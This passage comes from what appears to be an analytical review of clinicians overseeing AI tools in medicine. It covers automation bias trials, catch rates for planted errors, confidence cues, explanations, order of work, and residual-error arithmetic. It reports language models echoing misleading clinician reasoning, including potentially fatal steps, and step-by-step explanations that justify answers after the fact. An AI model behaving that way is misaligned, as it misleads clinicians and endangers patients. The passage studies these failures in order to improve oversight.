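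Physicians in an editing experiment may also notice an error but leave it uncorrected because they consider it insignificant. The experiment would record that error as missed, making the catch rate look lower than it is. The *RadMatch* team intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the fabrications as insignificant. Some of Biro's physicians may have noticed the misspelled drug name and left it for this reason. They are much less likely to have done so with the ketoacidosis error, and because the four catch rates were so close, excluding the misspelling would hardly change the average.

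The small samples make these figures imprecise but don't bias them. Five of 20 physicians caught the error, which is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47%. Even at the top of that range, more than half of such physicians would miss the error. A larger source of uncertainty is that the experiment used only four errors, and a different four might have been much easier or harder to spot. The NYU study had only ten editors, so the habits of a few residents could also have affected its results.

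The age of the models matters more for the NYU study than for Biro's. GPT-4 could not process a whole record at once, so the NYU tool had to write summaries of summaries, which Small and colleagues say frequently put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. Epic's tool has also since gained links from statements to the notes, which should make checking faster. If the NYU study were repeated today, the edited text would probably contain fewer errors.

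The researchers in Biro's experiment chose the four errors that the physicians saw, so a better model would not have made them easier to catch. A better model would produce fewer errors in practice, but those that remain can be hard to recognize. Two of the three scribes in the 2026 census recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no examination can have taken place. The doctor who made the call could catch this immediately, but a colleague reading the note later might have no reason to doubt it.

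## Whether clinicians overrule wrong predictions and advice

A physician who overrules a risk rating or a suggested diagnosis usually has no note in the record to prove her right, and has to trust her own judgement over the model's. Physicians can err by following wrong advice (overreliance) or by rejecting correct advice (underreliance). *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) points out that AI systems make the choice harder than older rule-based software did, because their errors are less predictable.

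### A trial with trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) describes a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

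Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

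The gap was probably wider on the three cases with planted errors, since the averages appear to cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points for the score and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. Some physicians may also never have seen an error, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

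Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians in this trial immune to wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken it, a limitation *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out. A later trial with 72 trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge as an extra safeguard.

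The study also had no group working without AI. On the three altered cases, physicians in the flawed group received bad advice and missed the good advice that the others had. Physicians without AI might also have scored about 73%. In that case, the errors would have cancelled the tool's benefit without lowering scores below what physicians would have achieved on their own. Qazi and colleagues therefore measured how much worse physicians scored with flawed advice than with error-free advice, which no clinic can count on getting.

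Two other details make the size of the effect less certain. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, six more than the results include. With only 22 people in each group, the missing six could shift the averages somewhat, though probably not by 14 points. Errors were also unusually frequent, appearing in half the cases, and a physician who spotted one may have become suspicious of the rest.

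### Experience and knowledge of the task

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the category, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The researchers made the first ten correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

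| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more often than the right one. A hospital that only watched its radiologists work with good advice therefore could not tell which of them could resist bad advice.

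This is evidence about people rather than any current system. No AI was involved, nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, and no patient depended on the answers. The result may not be specific to machines. The same review cites an experiment that gave physicians identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about equally under both labels.

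In a smaller study that the review describes, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as reassurance, much as Emily might treat a falsely low rating. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers had chosen a test set with many AI errors.

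In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger group of 223 physicians and nurses. The participants judged from photographs whether the skin at the edge of a wound was macerated (softened and damaged by moisture). They first did this without help, then made a total of 1,338 decisions with an AI recommendation on the screen. Whether the recommendation was correct affected their accuracy more than anything about the participants themselves, with an odds ratio of 10.0, compared with 2.44 for doing well in the unaided round and 1.89 for longer work experience.

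*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), misreports this result as a tenfold increase in the probability of a right decision with correct AI support. That would be impossible for anyone who was already right more than a tenth of the time. An odds ratio compares odds, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If a nurse has a 50% chance of being right after wrong advice, her odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. Her probability of being right nearly doubles, which is still a very large effect.

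In an earlier paper on the same task, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), Kücking, Hübner and colleagues analysed responses from 210 nurses and physicians. Each participant saw six images with recommendations, and half of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers had told participants about the recommendations but not that they could be wrong. On average, participants agreed with about 39% of the wrong ones, counting "not sure" as half an agreement.

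People with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, and people without it agreed with 46%. The difference shrank to about 12 points after adjustment for other characteristics but remained clear. Physicians and nurses had almost the same unadjusted rates, 38% and 39%, but after adjustment physicians agreed about 9 points less often. People who found the system more useful were more likely to agree with its wrong recommendations.

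The wound care certificate seems to have helped, perhaps because it is a qualification in the task itself, whereas Qazi's physicians had trained in the use of AI. A nurse who knows wounds can use that knowledge to judge a recommendation, while a general warning that models make mistakes does not tell her which recommendations are wrong. But the certificates were not randomly assigned, and nurses who seek extra training may be more careful anyway.

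### Mistakes physicians would have made anyway

A physician may give the same wrong diagnosis as the model because the case is misleading, rather than because the physician copied it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with an LLM-simulated patient on 40 difficult cases. In 140 consultations, an assistant based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, the software produced suggestions that the physician could not see.

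The researchers could then count how often physicians' first diagnoses matched suggestions the physicians had not seen. The counts below for right suggestions assume that every consultation without a wrong suggestion had a right one.

| Assistant's suggestion | Physicians who saw it and matched it | Physicians who did not see it but matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
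| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

The study suggests overreliance but is too small to establish it. If the match rate had been 40%, as it was among physicians who did not see the display, instead of 57%, about 21 of the 29 matches would still have happened, so the display may have caused about eight. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8 points.

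The overall counts allow a rougher check. If every first diagnosis that matched a correct suggestion was correct, then physicians reached the correct first diagnosis in 6 of 51 consultations (12%) when they saw a wrong suggestion, compared with 14 of 47 (30%) when they did not see it. The difference is in the same direction, but Cusacovich and colleagues did not plan this comparison and the numbers are small.

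Overall, physicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it, after adjustment. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds longer. The gain in accuracy over normal practice would probably be smaller, because the physicians without the assistant could not look anything up. On the easiest quarter of cases, physicians did slightly worse with the assistant. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, but the team published its data and analysis code.

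These errors arose naturally, whereas Qazi's team planted theirs. The assistant was wrong in more than a third of these deliberately hard consultations, and the physicians often found the same cases hard. Natural errors like these may be the most dangerous, since a physician who already leans towards the wrong diagnosis has little reason to question advice that supports it.

### Risk scores and triage levels

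Most evidence on whether clinicians overrule AI concerns diagnosis. Few experiments have deliberately included errors in risk scores or triage levels, the outputs most similar to Talk2Care's dot.

In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor with chest pain and asked them four multiple-choice questions on triage, risk and treatment. The physicians then saw advice from GPT-4 or asked it for advice, and could change their answers. Scores rose from 47% to 65% in the half who watched a white man and from 63% to 80% in the half who watched a Black woman.

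Physicians were evidently willing to change their minds. But the advice contained no planted errors, so the study did not test whether they would overrule wrong advice. It also used only one case, and its main results combine triage and risk with treatment. No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look alone.

Two other experiments studied decisions closer to judgements of urgency. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, 32 physicians in Vienna assessed 59 ward patients for admission to intensive care, with advice from what they believed were two AI systems. The main comparison was between a system that explained its advice and one that did not. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and received safe or unsafe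 recommendations for fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. In 93% of cases in the pilot, doctors agreed with the researchers about whether a recommendation was safe. Such a pilot helps show whether a reviewer's colleagues would also consider an error reasonable, in which case it would be unfair to blame her for accepting it.

Emergency departments already use AI to help triage patients. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes software that predicts a patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and uses these predictions to recommend a triage level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Nurses see the level with a short explanation and may choose a different one. A hospital could easily count how often nurses overrule the software, but the count alone would not show whether the recommendations they overruled were good or bad.

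Some of the diagnostic evidence should carry over reasonably well. A BI-RADS category is a graded rating of suspicion, and the wound task called for a yes-or-no judgement, so both resemble a risk flag more than they resemble an open-ended diagnosis. Wrong suggestions had large effects in both. Other features of a dashboard could make a wrong rating harder to overrule than a wrong diagnosis:

- If a model suggests that John's knee is infected, Emily can ask about fever and redness. A bare "low" gives her no particular claim to test.
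- Physicians in the diagnostic trials had to work through every case. Emily cannot disagree with a low rating on a message that she has not yet opened.
- In the chest pain study, physicians committed to an answer before they saw the advice. On Talk2Care's dashboard the dot comes first.

Emily also risks more by overruling a high rating than a low one. Overruling a low rating takes her a few minutes on a phone call, but if she overrules a high one and the patient comes to harm, her decision is on record. She may therefore accept false alarms more readily than false reassurance, at least at first. But if most flags turn out to be false, as in the hypothetical clinic, after some weeks she might start to dismiss them all, including the correct ones. Experiments that last an hour or two can't show this change.

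### Right advice that clinicians reject

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known sign that clinicians rely too little on AI. It randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

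The physicians would have scored far higher if they had copied the answers GPT-4 gave on its own. This does not prove that they saw right answers and rejected them. Some may have asked poor questions and received poor answers, and others may have stuck to a first impression. Goh and colleagues suggest explanations like these but did not test them.

In the Madrid consultations, physicians put a different diagnosis first in 16 of the 89 cases (18%) where the suggestion on the screen was correct. Some may have ranked the correct diagnosis second.

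Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after being told that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The article also cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) concludes that rejecting good advice does more damage than accepting bad advice.

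This seems to conflict with the mammography results, in which even experts followed bad suggestions. Both can be true, because the same person may follow a wrong suggestion on an unclear image and dismiss a correct one that contradicts a firm first impression. How often each mistake occurs also depends on the model's accuracy, since clinicians using a very accurate model have few chances to accept wrong advice and many to reject correct advice.

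A study has to measure what happens after both right and wrong advice. Otherwise, a physician who ignored every suggestion would look like a perfect reviewer if all the advice were wrong, as would one who accepted every suggestion if it were all right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that the accuracy of people interpreting X-rays rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 and fell by 9.6. In a 2023 trial reported by HealthDay News, standard models also raised clinicians' accuracy, while biased ones lowered it.

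From two such figures, it is possible to work out how accurate a model must be before it helps on balance. Let p be the share of advice that is right, G the gain in accuracy when it is right and L the loss when it is wrong:

Net change = p × G − (1 − p) × L

The net change is positive when p is greater than L ÷ (G + L). For all the X-ray readers together, that threshold is 4.8 ÷ 18.2, so the AI would help on balance if it were right more than 26% of the time. For the students, the threshold is 42%. For first diagnoses in the Madrid consultations, the gain and the loss were both about 18 points on the rough counts above, so the assistant would have to be right about half the time.

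The formula also helps explain why Kücking and colleagues found no clear overall effect of introducing AI. In their earlier paper, half the recommendations were wrong. If half were also wrong in the study of 223 professionals, similar gains and losses would have cancelled out. If the model had been right 90% of the time and the same people had reacted to it in the same way, they would have improved considerably. The overall result of any such experiment therefore depends heavily on the error rate the researchers chose.

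A hospital should be careful about using the formula for its own tool. The formula counts every error equally, so ten small improvements in ranking minor complaints would outweigh one missed case of sepsis. It also assumes that L stays the same as the model improves. If clinicians check less when errors are rare, an experiment in which a third or half of the advice is wrong will underestimate L.

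## Warnings, explanations and order of work tested as aids

The way a screen presents wrong advice affects how much accuracy clinicians lose to it. Designers can add a warning, show an explanation of the model's answer, or change whether the clinician or the model answers first. Researchers have tested most of these aids on written diagnostic cases, so the results apply only loosely to summaries and risk ratings.

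### Plain disclaimers

The simplest aid is a fixed warning such as "AI can make mistakes". It may make clinicians check the AI's advice more, or it may only make them discount all of the advice equally, whether or not it is correct.

Discounting everything equally usually does harm. If a warned clinician ignores a share r of the advice, right and wrong alike, the net change in accuracy from the earlier formula becomes:

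Net change with the warning = (1 − r) × net change without it

The warning reduces the tool's benefit and harm in the same proportion, so it helps only if the tool was doing more harm than good. For the X-ray readers described earlier, a tool that was right 90% of the time would add 11.6 points to accuracy. If a warning made them ignore a fifth of the tool's advice, the gain would fall to 9.3 points.

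A disclaimer that made clinicians check the advice could work better, because by checking they can tell right advice from wrong. The benefit would depend on whether they had the time and means to check.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reminded all participants that the AI's output could contain errors or gaps, so the trial had no unwarned group and could not measure the reminder's effect. A one-line warning may have little effect, since the physicians in Qazi's study scored lower when given flawed advice even though they had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs.

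### A benchmark figure and a traffic light

Unlike a disclaimer, a confidence cue can change from case to case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint by Qazi and colleagues, tested such a cue on 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician had six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

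One group of physicians saw the recommendations alone, while a second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured light. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in graded the physicians' reasoning, and the second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If that figure is an average over all six cases, and the cues made no difference on the three sound ones, the gain on the flawed cases was about 15 points. But the confidence interval is wide and includes a very small effect.

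The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so the result cannot show which of them worked. This matters because a hospital could display a benchmark figure on every screen for almost nothing, while the light needs ratings from three models for each recommendation. A trial with four groups (no cue, figure only, light only, both) would separate the effects. The figure alone probably has less effect than the light because, like a disclaimer, it is the same for every case.

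The registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* explains how the light's color is chosen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

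A green light on wrong advice should be rare, because a single rating of 99% turns the light orange. Wrong advice is more likely under an orange light. The researchers meant orange to keep physicians vigilant, but physicians who almost never see green may come to read orange as "probably fine".

The rule for red also compares two different quantities, the models' stated confidence and the share of benchmark questions that ChatGPT gets right. If all three models overstate their confidence, their average will seldom fall below that share, and many wrong recommendations will get an orange light instead of a red one. Averaging reduces the effect of one overconfident model but doesn't correct overconfidence that all three share.

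The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1 generates the recommendations and is one of the three models that rate them. In the trial, it rated text that the researchers had altered, which could easily differ from what it would have written. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might make some of the same ones.

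Suppose a model gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the light turns red for 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. Of the 830 recommendations without a red light, 20 are wrong (2.4%), so a physician could reasonably check those less closely. If the rating models shared most of the model's errors, the light might turn red for only 30 of the wrong recommendations and the same 90 right ones. Then 70 of the other 880 would be wrong (8.0%), not much better than the 10% without a light. If she still checked them less closely, she could accept more errors than before.

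The trial's registration lists the effect of different light colours as a secondary question. Results by colour would help, but they could show little about the effect of wrong lights because the trial included only three flawed cases.

Hiding an uncertain AI recommendation may be safer than marking it in orange. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. On average, AI assistance did not improve their accuracy. It worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI recommendations worsened performance. Rajpurkar proposed letting AI read the cases it is confident about, leaving the rest to clinicians, and showing clinicians AI advice only when they are unsure.

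### Explanations

A good explanation might let a clinician see why an AI's answer is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 in a randomized study of written cases. According to a summary by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Visual explanations typically colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. In principle, a clinician could notice that the coloured area has nothing to do with the suggested disease, but only if she knew what the colours meant and could judge the image herself. A clinician who can judge the image has less need of the explanation.

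Explanations may add little even when the model is not deliberately biased. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a visual explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the scans again.

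LLMs explain their answers in words, which a clinician can read without special training. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for presenting GPT-4's answers. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

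| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The figures are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. A radiologist "followed" the list if they gave the diagnosis listed first.

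The step-by-step format gave the highest accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors. The last column supports this conclusion only when the step-by-step format is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They seem to have been more accurate than that group because they accepted right answers more often and because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20.

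When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation was wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was also correct. They may have judged the diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the text. Either way, the explanation does not seem to have worked as a check.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning also depends on the analysis. Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with little or no explanation and 77.6% without AI. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, but this restriction removes the cases where the format could matter most. In another analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's correctness,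 step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage.

Physicians followed wrong answers from the list at a high rate, which is a reason for caution about that format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so physicians stop considering anything else. Part of the difference between the list and step-by-step reasoning could come from the cases, because GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven cases with the list and only four with step-by-step reasoning. Some radiologists would probably have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

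Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, and those with little or no explanation averaged 63. At 200 words a minute, the longer answers take about 38 seconds more per case, time a radiologist might instead spend on the scan.

An explanation helps a clinician check a model's answer if it contains a claim she can compare with something the model did not write. For example, if it mentions a bright rim around a lesion, she can look for the rim on the scan. An explanation that only says the findings are typical of an abscess gives her nothing to test and may make the answer sound more convincing. Bokov and colleagues cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

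An explanation can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Bokov and colleagues also cite evidence that step-by-step reasoning can justify an answer after the fact without mentioning the information that led to it. For example, the rim may be present even though the diagnosis was based on something else.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct AI advice, so it cannot show whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors. The paper acknowledges that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications and recommends testing how clinicians respond to it.

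### Who answers first

If Emily rated each message before seeing Talk2Care's risk dot, she would at least have her own rating to compare with it.

A trial by Everett and colleagues, published in its final form in 2026, compared the two orders of work. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. In one group, physicians saw the model's analysis before writing their own. In the other, they wrote their answers first, pasted them into the system with the case, and then revised them. The system could also compare the physician's answers with its own and critique both.

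Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second, a difference of 3.0 points that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The second group's initial answers, written without AI, scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

This is weaker support for showing the AI first than it seems, because the model scored about 90% alone, and anything that made physicians follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot show which order protects better when the advice is wrong. They suspect that AI answers are more persuasive when physicians see them first, and cite *Who Goes First?* (2022), a clinical imaging study, as evidence of such an effect.

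Other evidence also favors early advice, but it concerns average accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues mention research in which suggestions helped physicians who saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed over to the other.

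Having clinicians commit to an answer first lets researchers see when the AI changes a right answer to a wrong one. In Everett's AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, which used GPT-5, reports that correct answers rarely became wrong after clinicians saw the AI's suggestions. Clinicians with AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% without it and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. They evidently left many of the AI's correct suggestions unused, and the same caution may have protected them from some of its incorrect ones.

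### When the model repeats the clinician

Letting the clinician answer first creates a different problem if the model can see her answer. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's input. After the trial, they compared the model's diagnoses in a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, with the diagnoses that physicians in the AI-second group had written before consulting it.

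When the model had seen the physician's answers, its list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it answered first, its list included all three diagnoses given by a physician in the other group for the same case only 3% of the time. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Each half had 29 cases, so 48% is 14 cases and 3% is one. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap for diagnoses.

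A physician may take it as independent confirmation when an AI returns the same three diagnoses she gave it. Some of the agreement may be genuine, but she cannot tell how much.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) examined the problem on a larger scale, using simulations without live clinicians. They tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analysed a case alone, then received it again with a clinician's reasoning, which was either expert and included the right diagnosis, or misleading and left it out. The researchers still instructed the model to do its own analysis.

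All 21 model variants included the right diagnosis more often when given expert reasoning, by an average of 20.4 points. Some of this gain was probably repetition, since the text they received contained the right answer. Misleading reasoning lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 variants.

Misleading reasoning affected some models much more than others. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and between 1.7 and 4.4 at higher reasoning settings. More reasoning did not consistently help the Claude Sonnet 4.5 variants, which lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points. A hospital would therefore have to test the model and setting it uses.

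The misleading reasoning also included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly take, and clinicians rated how much harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11.1%. These figures probably count a step if it appeared in any of 20 runs, so a single answer would contain fewer. The models might also have recommended some of these steps without the clinician's suggestion.

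Lopez and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it needs 20 times the computation. The other was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure of her reasoning. For the three models tested this way, it recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input.

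A simpler precaution would be to keep the physician's and the model's opinions apart until both are complete. The software could send the model only the case, store its answer, and show it after the physician had written hers. Agreement between the two would then mean more. Everett's trial did not test this, because one group of physicians saw the model's answer first and the other group gave the model their own.

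### The model as the checker

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual roles by having a model check the clinicians. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe its tool, AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o. When a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to the model and shows one of three signals:

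- Green means no concerns and needs no action.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read.
- Red means a safety concern, which the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician still makes every decision. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and the study compared visits with and without it, covering 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated visits from the written records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

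Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, or about 5.5 per 100. Combined with a relative fall of 16%, this implies that errors dropped from about 35% of visits to 29%. The improvement is useful, but most of the diagnostic errors remain.

AI Consult also receives the clinician's diagnosis before it responds, so the result seems to conflict with Lopez's finding that GPT-4o is especially easy to steer. The task may explain some of the difference. Penda prompts the model to look for problems and gives it examples of each colour, whereas Lopez and colleagues asked for a fresh diagnosis and plan. GPT-4o may still have approved many wrong diagnoses because the clinician had written them down. The 16% is a net figure, so it already includes any harm from false green signals.

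How Penda introduced the tool also mattered. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early tests also produced too many red alerts, so the team raised the threshold for them. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

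Clinicians who had the tool also seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. This could mean that care improved, or that clinicians learned what to write to avoid an alert.

In the study, Penda assigned the tool to clinicians rather than individual patients, so differences between the two groups of clinicians could explain part of the result. The raters judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes could improve the ratings more than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Safety reports showed no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but they include only harm that someone noticed and reported.

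Several of the researchers work for Penda, and others work for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provided most of the care. Clinicians with longer training might make fewer errors for the tool to catch and might dismiss its alerts more readily.

Faster models give more timely advice but may also be more likely to accept misleading input. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because late advice is of little use. In Lopez's simulations, however, GPT-5 resisted misleading input better when it spent more time reasoning.

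A clinic could adapt Penda's approach to Talk2Care by letting Emily choose a follow-up action and alerting her only if the model found a problem with it. She would then judge each message before the model could influence her. But she would have no risk ratings to help her decide which messages to open first, and an urgent one could wait while she read the others. Sorting the messages by risk and hiding the dot would not keep her judgment independent, because she could infer a message's rating from its place in the queue.

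## How much error remains after review, and how to measure it

However a clinic arranges the review, some of the model's errors will get past Emily. The residual error is the share of all outputs that are still wrong afterwards:

Residual error = model's error rate × (1 − catch rate) + errors that reviewers introduce

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, and 50 of them (5%) contain an error that could matter to the patient. If reviewers catch a third of these, roughly the rate PcMED Project reports for Biro's physicians, they correct or reject about 17 and use the other 33. The residual error rate is then 3.3%, not counting any errors the reviewers add.

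The 5% is plausible for at least one kind of tool. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians at UC Davis Health noticed an error that could cause serious harm in 19 of 356 AI-drafted visit notes, or 5.3%, and they may have missed others. The catch rate comes from a different kind of text, replies to patients, so the 33 is an illustration and not a forecast for any product.

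The table varies both inputs and gives the number of wrong drafts that clinicians would use out of 1,000.

| Drafts with a consequential error | One third caught | Two thirds caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67 | 33 | 10 |
| 5% | 33 | 17 | 5 |
| 2% | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 7 | 3 | 1 |

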